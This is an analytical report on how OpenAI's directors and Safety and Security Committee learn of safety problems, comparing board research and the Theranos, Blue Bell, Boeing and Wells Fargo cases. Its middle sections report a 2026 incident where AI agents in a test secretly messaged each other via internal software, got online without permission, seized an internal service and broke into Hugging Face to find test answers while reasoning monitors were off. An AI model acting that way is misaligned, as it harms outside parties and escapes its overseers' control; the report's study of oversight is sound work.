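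But all three measures of performance are financial. A board that delayed a dangerous model might lower the return on assets and still have done its job, so we can't conclude from the study whether OpenAI has too many outside directors. Its more general lesson, that outsiders are less useful where learning about the company is hard, probably applies to OpenAI too, because directors need information to stop a release just as they need it to approve a merger.

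The measure of information costs is also rough, as Tung points out. Directors can see far more than analysts, so a company that puzzles investors may be clear to its own board. The opposite problem is more relevant to safety. Analysts could forecast a company's earnings accurately without knowing about its failed safety tests.

Tung's other, more encouraging caveat is that managers can change how hard it is to learn about a company, which Duchin and his colleagues treated as fixed. Tung cites research finding that Indian companies improved their accounts when foreign banks entered their markets, perhaps to get better loan terms. The SSC's approval right may have a similar effect on OpenAI's managers.

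The study also found that directors' expertise had no significant effect on financial performance. Yet many companies have appointed directors for their knowledge of particular subjects, such as climate or cybersecurity, and *Specialist Directors* (Nili and Shapira, 2024) describes how investors, regulators and courts have pressed them to do so. But the 2010 study measured expertise by attributes such as a background in finance, a university post or an executive job elsewhere. It therefore provides little evidence about whether someone who has spent a career in machine learning would be better at spotting a weak safety test.

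Research on nonprofits more strongly supports having experts on boards. *Board Capture in the Nonprofit Sector?* (2025) links a lack of board expertise to keeping executives for a long time despite poor performance, though it too measures performance by financial results.

### How many hours directors work

Directors of American public companies report spending roughly 240 to 320 hours a year on a board. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024) found an average of 242 hours, compared with 148 at private companies. Another edition of its survey, which asked directors about their most complex board and counted travel, put the public company figure at 321. The National Association of Corporate Directors found in 2025 that the figure had risen over a decade from under 250 hours to over 300.

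The 260 hours reported on OpenAI's tax return for 2024 are therefore normal for a large company, and so is the board's size. Jones's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* reports that most American public companies have eight to twelve directors. OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that its directors do not neglect their work by ordinary standards, but critics think those standards are too low for this board.

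Working more hours would help only up to a point. NACD warns that people may then start to question directors' independence. A director who works half the week at a company for a matching salary begins to resemble one of its managers.

How directors divide their time may matter as much as how many hours they work. In *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) found that boards supervised better when most of their independent directors served on at least two of the three main committees. These boards were less likely to overpay the chief executive, their companies manipulated earnings less, and the chief executive's job depended more on results. But they gave worse advice on strategy. For the SSC, this would be a good trade, since OpenAI can get strategic advice from many other people.

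Directors' other commitments also seem to affect how well they monitor management. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) found that companies where most outside directors sat on three or more boards were less profitable, and their chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results. These busy, independent boards were no better at removing chief executives for poor results than boards dominated by insiders. The likely explanation is that busy people check less, which applies to safety as well as profit. Several of OpenAI's directors run other companies, which probably takes more of their time than extra board seats would.

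### The Board 3.0 proposal

Law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon think the ordinary board has outlived its usefulness at complex companies. *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2020) describes the directors as "thinly informed," short of resources and only moderately motivated. Management largely sets the agenda and chooses what information the directors get, and they have nobody to prepare an independent analysis.

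The bank JPMorgan Chase, for example, grew from 9,662 employees at its predecessor in 1976 to 256,981 in 2019, while its board shrank from 24 directors in 1975 to 11 or 12 by 2002. A larger board would not have solved the problem of keeping directors informed, because a group that is too big cannot discuss anything properly. Extra committees let directors specialize, but each committee may not know what the others have learned.

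Gilson and Gordon argue that directors in this position rely heavily on the share price. Directors often trust it more than any other measure because it reflects the work of analysts and investors outside management's control. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so its directors lack this measure. If OpenAI lists its shares, the price will reflect what investors expect the company to earn, but it could easily rise when the company announces a model that the SSC ought to stop. On safety, OpenAI's directors are therefore worse placed than the directors Gilson and Gordon worry about.

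The proposal borrows from private equity firms, which buy companies and supervise them closely. These companies' boards rarely have more than six members and sometimes meet every week. The private equity firms' staff set the agenda and question the managers who report to the chief executive. A firm's senior staff and analysts can spend thousands of hours a year supervising one company.

A public company that adopted Board 3.0 would keep its ordinary directors and add a few with more time and a large financial stake. These new directors would sit on a strategy committee, with support from an internal office of analysts and money for outside consultants. They would have term limits so that they did not grow too close to management. An earlier article, *Captured Boards* (Nili and Kastiel 2017), argued for a similar "board suite" to support directors.

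The analysts' office would suit OpenAI well, and it closely resembles the staff that Not For Private Gain wants for the SSC. Gilson and Gordon also want the new directors to be paid mostly in long-term stock, which would not suit OpenAI because it would give members of a safety committee a personal reason to approve profitable releases. A fixed salary and a reputation for careful work would be safer incentives.

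There is little direct evidence that Board 3.0 would work. Gilson and Gordon point to the high returns of the best private equity firms, but these firms also load companies with debt, give managers large stakes and can dismiss them quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from better-informed directors. Gilson and Gordon also admit that the new office would be expensive and might cause friction with management, so they propose it as an option for companies complex enough to need it.

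Several experienced directors and lawyers responded at a conference in May 2021, and the Journal of Applied Corporate Finance printed the discussion as *Board 3.0* (2021). Les Brun, who chaired two companies, largely agreed with the diagnosis. When he first joined a public company's board, he was shocked by how little his fellow directors knew or wanted to know. But he thought directors had since improved and could already demand more resources if they wanted them.

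Stephen Fraidin, a mergers lawyer, said that ordinary boards already become well informed when they consider a merger, because they hire bankers and lawyers and question them. If he is right, part-time directors can handle a difficult decision as long as they have expert help and know that the decision is coming. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could treat the release of a major model the same way, but it would still need another way to notice problems between releases.

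Sandra Wijnberg, who chaired two audit committees, thought it mattered most that the board, not management, set the agenda. She thought good committees could do much of what Gilson and Gordon wanted by looking closely at the company's most serious risks. The law professor Edward Rock objected that companies differ too much for one model to suit them all, and preferred to start from arrangements that had already worked somewhere.

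### What audit committees and banks do differently

The audit committee is the most established way to give part-time directors information that management does not control. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of an American listed company chooses and oversees the outside auditor. It can hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must pay for them. It must also set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. At many companies, the internal auditors also report to the committee.

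The evidence is fairly encouraging. According to Tung, companies with independent audit committees manipulate their earnings less. Earlier research he cites found that such committees do not improve a company's performance, but their purpose is to make its accounts reliable. The finding on earnings manipulation applies to safety better than most research on boards does, because it concerns the accuracy of management's reports rather than the company's profits.

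An SSC with the same powers could appoint an outside evaluator at the PBC's expense and receive safety complaints directly, without its members having to work full-time. But auditors have detailed accounting standards and long experience of applying them, while evaluators of advanced AI still disagree about which tests matter and what a good result means. A safety audit would be better at showing whether the company had run a test and reported it honestly than whether the model was safe. Such an audit could still have settled most of the disputes over what the DSB had approved.

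Gilson and Gordon note that boards have had less success with outside consultants on executive pay than with auditors. A consultant who hopes for more work from management has a reason to please it, though Gilson and Gordon do not attribute the difference to how consultants are chosen. The SSC should therefore choose any evaluator itself, as it should with borrowed staff.

The Federal Reserve went further in its 2021 guidance for the largest American bank holding companies, which says that an effective board tells senior managers what information it needs and supports the independence of internal auditors and risk managers. At OpenAI, the SSC might similarly have a standing requirement that managers report every failed test, every exemption from review and every serious incident, including those they think unimportant. Managers could still withhold information, but they would be breaking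 an explicit rule.

It is hard to tell how much such guidance achieves by itself, because supervisors also send examiners who can read a bank's records and tell its directors what managers have missed. An AI company's directors would get comparable help only if governments examined AI companies as closely as they examine banks.

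## What reached the directors during the safety incidents of 2026

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, on May 12, 2026, is the best public evidence that OpenAI's managers now bring important matters to the directors before acting. That same day, an AI agent in training at OpenAI left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although the company had not intended the agents to be able to contact one another. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The break-in is a test of whether the directors also hear about unexpected problems.

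### What Kolter's testimony establishes

The SSC's questions and requests for data held models up "in many other times" besides its two formal requests for delay, Kolter said, according to the trial transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. So the SSC hears about at least some releases early enough to affect them, and managers wait for its approval.

He testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work and gave few details. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether it found anything wrong. If the committee had to ask for more data repeatedly, managers' first reports may often have left out something it needed.

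Kolter also knew how OpenAI organized its safety work. Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that he said about 200 people worked on safety and described their teams. One was the preparedness team, which *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI dissolved shortly before the July break-in. It is unclear whether managers consulted the SSC first.

His testimony is limited mainly because all his examples concern releases. The SSC's formal responsibilities cover both the development and deployment of models, but a final review happens only when the company wants to release something. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the committee could have reviewed every release perfectly without hearing about it.

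### Who knew what before the break-in

During a cybersecurity test, AI agents that should have worked separately left messages for one another and got onto the internet through flaws in internal software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident on August 26, a long technical report and a summary. The dates in the table come from these accounts. The last column assumes that the chief executive tells the directors everything he knows.

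| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | Who is known to have known | Could a candid chief executive have told the directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and agents had gone online without permission | An internal team | Only if the team's observation had reached him |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity came from a cybersecurity test | On-call responders, who advised that stopping the test was not required | Only if the responders' finding had reached him |
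| July 5 to 7 | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, which then crashed | Incident responders and their leaders | Yes, if they had told him, though they did not see what it meant |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Staff who contacted Hugging Face as a customer | Only that the attack had happened |
| July 20 | OpenAI's own agents were probably the attackers | Incident responders, who were reporting to executives | Yes |
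| July 21 | OpenAI announced its models' involvement | The public | Yes |

According to OpenAI's technical report, responders on June 27 traced suspicious activity to a test in which agents were using internal software as an improvised message board. When that software crashed a week later, the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. People at OpenAI had come across it at least twice by then, and neither discovery had reached those leaders. The June finding may look clearer in the report than it did to the staff on call, but the information still stopped well below the chief executive.

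On July 5 the responders found much more serious evidence, including an unauthorized user account and software that let agents run commands. They took the service offline, removed the login details the agents had been sharing, and told the software's developer about the flaw. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet within about a day and began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on July 11.

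The responders seem to have treated the first compromise as a software flaw, which they had fixed. It was also evidence of what the models would do to complete a task, and they did it again using a second flaw. Not For Private Gain thinks the details OpenAI released "strongly suggest that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable." OpenAI concedes part of this in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response and that weaknesses in how the company escalated warnings contributed to the incident.

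Even after the attack, OpenAI did not immediately recognize it as the work of its own agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI asked it the next day whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A separate security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to the agents, and on July 20 it found that the login details they had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

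### When the directors heard

OpenAI does not appear to have said when it first told the SSC or either board. The technical report has a timetable of the agents' actions, many timed to the minute, but no entry for telling the directors. OpenAI wrote that its teams reported regularly to "executive leadership" during the response. That presumably included Altman, who is on both boards, so at least one director probably knew by about July 20. This does not establish when the outside directors knew, which is what matters here.

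The SSC had heard about the incident by July 24 at the latest, when a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing it "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee."

The SSC may have heard several days earlier. In its announcement of July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls and how they affected research. OpenAI has since updated the announcement several times, but if that sentence was in the original version, managers briefed the committee within about a day of connecting the agents to Hugging Face. The sentence is only about the new controls, though, so it does not establish that managers had also told the committee about the warnings they had missed.

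Much less is known about the two months before the attack. In September, after both accounts had come out, Not For Private Gain wrote that it did not know whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures or whether the committee took part in the decisions that followed. OpenAI has not claimed that the directors knew. If they knew about the events of July 5 and let the tests resume, the committee shares responsibility for that decision. If they did not know, the committee was reviewing releases while a serious safety problem developed in a part of the company it was not hearing about.

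There is no public sign that managers took the matter to the PBC's board before July 20, so Kolter's right to that board's papers probably did not help him learn of it before then.

### What candor could and could not have done

The former directors complained that Altman knew things and did not tell them. In the Hugging Face incident, the problem was mostly that information did not reach management. If OpenAI's account is right, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board until after the attack, and Altman is unlikely to have known more than they did. In that case, even a more candid chief executive could not have told the directors about it in June.

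Managers are still responsible for some of what the directors were not told, because a manager can report a fact without understanding its significance. By July 5 the leaders of the response knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. They could have told the SSC, "Our agents broke into our own software and crashed it, and we plan to restart the tests on Tuesday." That message would have been complete and useful, and Kolter might well have asked why the agents had done it and what would stop them from doing it again. Nothing public indicates that the leaders deliberately kept this from anyone. They may have had no rule requiring them to report it.

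People at OpenAI also knew which safeguards they were using. The company normally checked many of its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run those monitors on the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Managers could not have told directors about the message board because they did not know it existed, but a director who learned in May that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills without monitoring their reasoning could still have objected. It is not known whether anyone told the SSC about this gap.

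Nearly all the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI, and it would help the company in the lawsuit California has since brought if its leaders did not understand the danger. But the account is embarrassing, and a company inventing a flattering story would probably have left out the responders' decision on June 27. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while," which suggests that some staff had seen a pattern, but not that they had told senior managers about it.

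Employee reporting channels were unlikely to help much here. The team that saw the message board in May had no particular colleague to complain about and may have considered it a technical curiosity. Information like this is usually passed upward only if collecting it is part of someone's routine job.

The directors would also have struggled to act in time. Responders discovered the July compromise on a Sunday, and the tests restarted that Tuesday. A committee of four people with other jobs would have had to meet, understand what had happened and decide within two days. A rule made in advance would work better. For example, the SSC could require that whenever agents escape from a test environment, the tests stay off until its chair or an expert it chooses has seen an explanation.

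### What OpenAI changed afterward

OpenAI's new rules mainly address the delay between staff noticing a problem and managers understanding it. The company is adding instructions on misaligned models to its plan for handling safety incidents. The instructions will define which behavior staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might have stopped the June 27 test the same day if the system had classed the alert as severe.

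Better-informed managers can tell directors more, so these changes should help the board indirectly. But the new protocol, as OpenAI describes it in the technical report, does not require anyone to notify the SSC. OpenAI could easily add that requirement. An event that makes OpenAI pause a test and call in several teams is probably serious enough for a short message to Kolter the same day.

The SSC also oversaw the investigation. This gave the directors a reason to question managers about the missed warnings, and they could ask for more before OpenAI published its findings. Still, the company was investigating its own response, with help from outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. In the review of Altman's dismissal, by contrast, WilmerHale reported to a special committee of directors. OpenAI wrote that the investigation and the fixes had gone through its "established safety governance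 processes," but it described the SSC's role in general terms and did not say what the committee had asked for or changed.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before the company's July 24 statement, saying that OpenAI was still investigating. The August reports answered many questions about the agents. OpenAI also let the research groups METR and Redwood Research study the models' behavior and publish their own findings, which gave the directors an account to compare with management's.

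OpenAI made at least one decision that summer that should have involved the SSC. It paused reinforcement learning training on its latest models intended for release, and on August 26 it wrote that its largest planned training run remained on hold. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later. If the SSC had to approve the restart, it was overseeing how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. That would be an important addition to what Kolter described in May. OpenAI's account of the pause does not mention the committee.

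In mid-September OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents and set up a process for disclosing future ones. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI did so only after the Hugging Face attack. Managers had not necessarily been hiding the other incidents, since some problems apparently became visible only because people had started looking for them. By late July, OpenAI's review had found a few other cases in which models had used login details exposed on the internet to enter outside accounts, including some in unrelated tests.

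A public disclosure process could also be useful to directors. To publish incidents, the company has to collect them from many teams and decide how serious each one was, and it could give the same list to the SSC. Ideally the SSC would also see the cases managers decided not to publish, because an incident that seems too small to announce could resemble the message board of May. Little is known about whether the process requires the company to share either with the SSC. If it does not, directors could again learn about an important event only when the public does.

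### The embedded assessors

OpenAI announced on November 16 that staff from four outside organizations would examine its safety work from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The four differ in who receives their results, which is the most important question for the directors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the clearest connection to the board. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the SSC will receive a complete, unredacted version of its findings. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public version, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these, which makes the SSC's copy especially valuable. Transluce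 takes disagreements about access or redactions first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the SSC. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

This channel still depends on managers for much of its content, though not on the chief executive deciding that something is worth mentioning. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although the company covers its computing costs.

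Goodfire works mainly for management. It studies what happens inside models to monitor and correct their training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The work may make the models safer, but directors should not count it as an independent check on what managers tell them.

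It is less clear whether the SSC receives the full findings of the other two groups, Apollo Research and METR. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a conclusion that is merely unfavorable. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It also plans to test the company's monitors.

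METR's assignment would probably have missed the beginning of the Hugging Face incident, because the message board first appeared while OpenAI was training several research models, not in its largest run. Apollo's assignment would have been more likely to catch it, since it covers training, testing and internal use. Assessors can find problems only in the areas OpenAI opens to them, and few people were watching the area where the problem occurred in May.

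Critics object most to the limits on talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

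These limits matter for failures like the one in 2026. A team saw the message board in May, and the responders traced it in June. An assessor who could talk freely to both, or read what they wrote to each other, might have connected the two observations before the leaders did. Von Arx made a similar point, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots." A formal list of approved people is likely to favor people managers already consider relevant.

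OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and Lama Ahmad, who leads the program, said they have deep access to sensitive tools and models. Some limits are reasonable, because outsiders who could read every message would see trade secrets and private matters as well as safety problems. Mowshowitz gave a fair assessment, welcoming OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit four credible assessors but finding the program well short of what Altman had promised.

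The directors should not have to wait until publication to learn of a serious finding. Under its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks them to allow time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit, but it means the company may know about a serious finding for some time before the public does. Transluce's announcement does not give a date for sending its findings to the SSC. Transluce's six-week pilot was due to begin only in early December, so it is too early to know what the committee will learn from it.

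### The first annual mission report

The PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission was due in the autumn of 2026, but it had apparently not come out by early December. OpenAI may be counting the year differently. So far, the public has no official account of how well the new arrangements keep directors informed.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain in the report what part the SSC played in the decisions leading up to the Hugging Face attack and what it did after learning of the earlier incidents. It also asked when and how the committee had delayed releases, which would supply much of what Kolter's testimony left out.

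OpenAI could answer the most important questions by publishing when the SSC first heard about the message board, the June alert and the July compromise, and whether it knew before the tests resumed. Confidentiality would be a weak reason to withhold this information, since OpenAI has already published the minute at which its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

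## What Theranos, Boeing and other firms show about uninformed boards

Directors of some other companies have had to explain, in court or in published investigations, when they first heard that something was wrong. Four of the best-documented cases involve the blood-testing company Theranos, the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the aircraft manufacturer Boeing and the bank Wells Fargo. In each case, people inside the company knew about a serious problem long before most directors understood it.

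These cases are useful for seeing where information stops on its way to the directors. We can't tell from them how often boards are badly informed, because the cases became famous only after something went wrong.

### The warnings at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Its directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and James Mattis, a retired general. Two other directors had trained as doctors, but no outside director had made a career in laboratory testing.

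According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2018 complaint against Holmes, Theranos's own analyzer could perform only a small number of tests, and the company ran most patient tests on other manufacturers' machines. Mattis testified at her criminal trial in 2021 that he had not known this while he was a director.

Laboratory staff did know. Two of them, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, the director's grandson, left in 2014 after questioning the accuracy of the tests. Both tried to warn George Shultz, but he believed Holmes, according to *Bad Blood* (2018) by John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company. Shultz heard the warning directly rather than through management, but he could not judge a technical dispute himself, and the board had no expert of its own to ask. The board could have hired an outside laboratory to test the same patients' blood and compare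 the results.

Holmes also held nearly all the voting power by then, so the directors could not have dismissed her. An earlier Theranos board could have, and in 2008 it almost did. According to Carreyrou, two executives warned a director that the company's revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The directors decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in about two hours, and the two executives lost their jobs.

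The truth came out through Carreyrou's articles, which began in October 2015, and through government inspectors Cheung had complained to. Theranos closed in 2018, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

### What the duty of oversight requires

Delaware law usually protects directors who believed in good faith what managers told them. But directors can lose this protection if they don't make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting problems to them. This duty of oversight comes from Judge William Allen's 1996 decision about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over claims that it made illegal payments to doctors. Allen also wrote that a claim that directors breached this duty is possibly the hardest kind in corporate law for a plaintiff to win, and he approved a settlement in which the directors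 paid nothing.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors break it if they make no real effort to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Both require bad faith, so directors who set up a poor system or honestly misread a warning have not broken the rule.

Most claims fail long before trial. The right to sue belongs to the company, so a stockholder normally has to persuade the court that the directors cannot decide impartially whether the company should sue them. The stockholder also needs specific facts about what happened in the boardroom, usually from the company's minutes. Charles Elson, a retired law professor, said in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) that Caremark set so demanding a standard that nobody expected a board "would get caught in the trap."

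### Blue Bell's missing food safety reports

Elson, who now sits on Blue Bell's board, said this changed with the Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. In early 2015, an outbreak of listeria bacteria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to the decision.

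Jack Marchand, a stockholder, alleged that managers had known about repeated positive tests for listeria, but that the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The lower court dismissed his suit, reasoning that the directors had received reports on operations from managers and outsiders and so had not completely failed to set up a reporting system, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra.

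The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Blue Bell had food safety programs and nominally complied with federal rules, but according to the complaint the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. A board does not have a reporting system if managers raise food safety only when they choose to. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the judges as calling food safety "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation." A court can infer bad faith if a board makes no effort to stay informed about something that important.

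The court ruled on Marchand's complaint without deciding what had happened. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's specific allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. The case took seven more years to reach trial, partly because a committee of Blue Bell's board spent time investigating the claims.

The trial, which began in February 2026, was the first on an oversight claim. Andy Kollman, the quality control manager during the outbreak, testified that Blue Bell found possible listeria in its products in 2011. The chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the ice cream, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). The judge, Nathan Cook, also seemed interested in sanitation complaints the US Army had made before the outbreak, Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns*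 (2026) reported.

If Kollman is right, requiring managers to send every test result to the board would not have been enough, because a chief executive who stops the testing leaves no results to send. The directors would also have had to decide how much testing the company must do. OpenAI created a similar gap by leaving monitoring off before the Hugging Face break-in, though nobody has suggested that its managers were trying to avoid bad news.

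The directors' testimony about how they monitored food safety "raised the court's eyebrows," according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026). That analysis, written in April before any ruling, still described a win for the directors as very likely because bad faith is so hard to prove. At other companies, insurers have often paid to settle oversight claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes. As a result, directors know that these cases can be expensive but have had very little guidance on how good a reporting system has to be.

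### Boeing's board before and after the first crash

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, faulty data from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

People at Boeing had seen signs of the danger years earlier. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic, according to a House committee's 2020 report on the plane. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software.

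None of this seems to have reached the directors before the first crash. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery considered a complaint that stockholders had built from Boeing's internal records. According to the complaint, no board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety, and the board did not discuss it regularly. Managers were not required to report to the board on safety, so they did so when they saw fit and mostly shared good news. They reviewed safety problems among themselves but had no process for passing their findings to the board, and employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the directors.

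Boeing's managers and directors could reasonably have believed that the FAA was checking the plane. Zurn did not accept the FAA's checks as a substitute for the board's own monitoring, just as the Delaware Supreme Court had not accepted Blue Bell's compliance with food regulations.

The directors' response to the first crash is harder to defend. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured them that the plane was safe and rejected a news report that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS. They did not open their own investigation, and the 737 MAX kept flying until the second crash. Zurn found that the complaint supported both kinds of oversight claim, that the directors had made no good-faith effort to monitor safety and that they had ignored a clear warning after the first crash.

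Zurn found evidence of bad faith partly in what a director, David Calhoun, had told the press. He said the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had helped to assess the risk, which the plaintiffs alleged was false. She inferred that at least some directors knew what they should have been doing.

Like the Blue Bell opinion, this was a ruling on a complaint. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, according to another article on JD Supra. The amount is evidence that the claim was a serious threat, but insurers paid it, so we can't treat it as an admission or even as what the directors would have paid themselves.

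Boeing's board created an aerospace safety committee in 2019, more than four years before a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Federal investigators found that workers had removed the panel at the factory and reinstalled it without its four bolts, and Boeing could not find a record of the work. Having a safety committee is better than not having one, but it can't learn about work that nobody has recorded.

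### How Wells Fargo's directors heard 230 instead of 2,522

For years, employees in Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, tried to meet sales targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed thousands of these employees. The best source on what the directors knew is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from the law firm Shearman & Sterling.

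The table compares what directors heard with the bank's own figures. Some of the figures include employees who resigned.

| Date | What directors heard | What the bank's records contained |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Brief references among other kinds of staff misconduct | Complaints and dismissals that had mostly been rising since 2007 |
| February 2015 | The risk had fallen from high to medium | 1,293 departures over sales abuses in 2014 |
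| May 2015 | 230 dismissals from one investigation | 1,229 departures in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014 |
| May 2016 | 1,327 departures in 2014 and 960 in 2015, reported to the audit committee | The same figures |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 dismissals since 2011, disclosed in settlements with regulators | The same total |

Before the May 2015 meeting, shortly after the city of Los Angeles sued the bank, the board's Risk Committee asked for the total number of dismissals. The chief executive, John Stumpf, told the managers preparing the presentation that the committee would probably want this information. A draft said that about 1% of the division's employees had lost their jobs over sales abuses in 2013 and 2014, but someone deleted the figure during a conference call.

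The investigators interviewed people who had been on the call, and all of them said they could not remember why. The Wells Fargo report concluded that Claudia Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, had most likely called the figure unreliable, with support from Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division. The committee heard only that 230 people had lost their jobs in a narrower investigation. The total for the two years was 2,522, about eleven times as many.

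Stumpf defended the sales culture and played down its problems, but he had asked for the right number, and managers below him removed it. The chief executive's candor was therefore not enough to inform the board, even though it had asked a precise question. The committee could have asked the head of internal investigations the same question, since he had the figures and had defended them.

Before 2014, the problem was mainly that managers buried the abuses in long reports. Papers for the audit committee had mentioned sales misconduct since at least 2002, often in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages that also covered embezzlement, expense fraud and many other subjects. An outside director with a few hours to prepare was unlikely to notice it. A Los Angeles Times article in December 2013 finally drew the directors' attention to the misconduct.

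The bank also had more than 10,000 employees watching for risks by early 2016. But the Community Bank's risk officers answered mainly to that division's managers, and the bank's chief risk officer depended on Russ Anderson for much of what he knew. Internal auditors checked whether particular controls worked and generally did not ask why so many employees were breaking the rules. This qualifies the argument that OpenAI's directors need staff. A handful of analysts working for the Safety and Security Committee would probably tell it more than a much larger safety department that reported to management.

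The directors' account of how little they knew deserves some skepticism. They say they learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the settlements, which appears to be true, but their audit committee had known about nearly 2,300 of the departures since May 2016. Several directors had also doubted Tolstedt for months. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the Risk Committee, thought she was deliberately misleading the board. In December 2015, he and the lead independent director told Stumpf that she could no longer lead the division effectively, yet she stayed in charge until the end of July 2016.

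The report admits that the board should have pushed harder to replace her and insisted on more detailed plans from management. Bloxham (2017) thought it still said too little about the board's failings, in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*. Hernandez sat on the four-member committee that oversaw the investigation, and its findings are rather favorable to him. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended opposing 12 of the bank's 15 directors, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

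Even so, Wells Fargo published far more than OpenAI did after WilmerHale's review. Its report is about 110 pages long, names executives, gives dates and figures, and describes disputes over what to tell the board. The bank released it while facing government investigations and demands from stockholders that it sue its own leaders. A company can therefore publish a detailed account despite legal risk, though the risk may make doing so more expensive.

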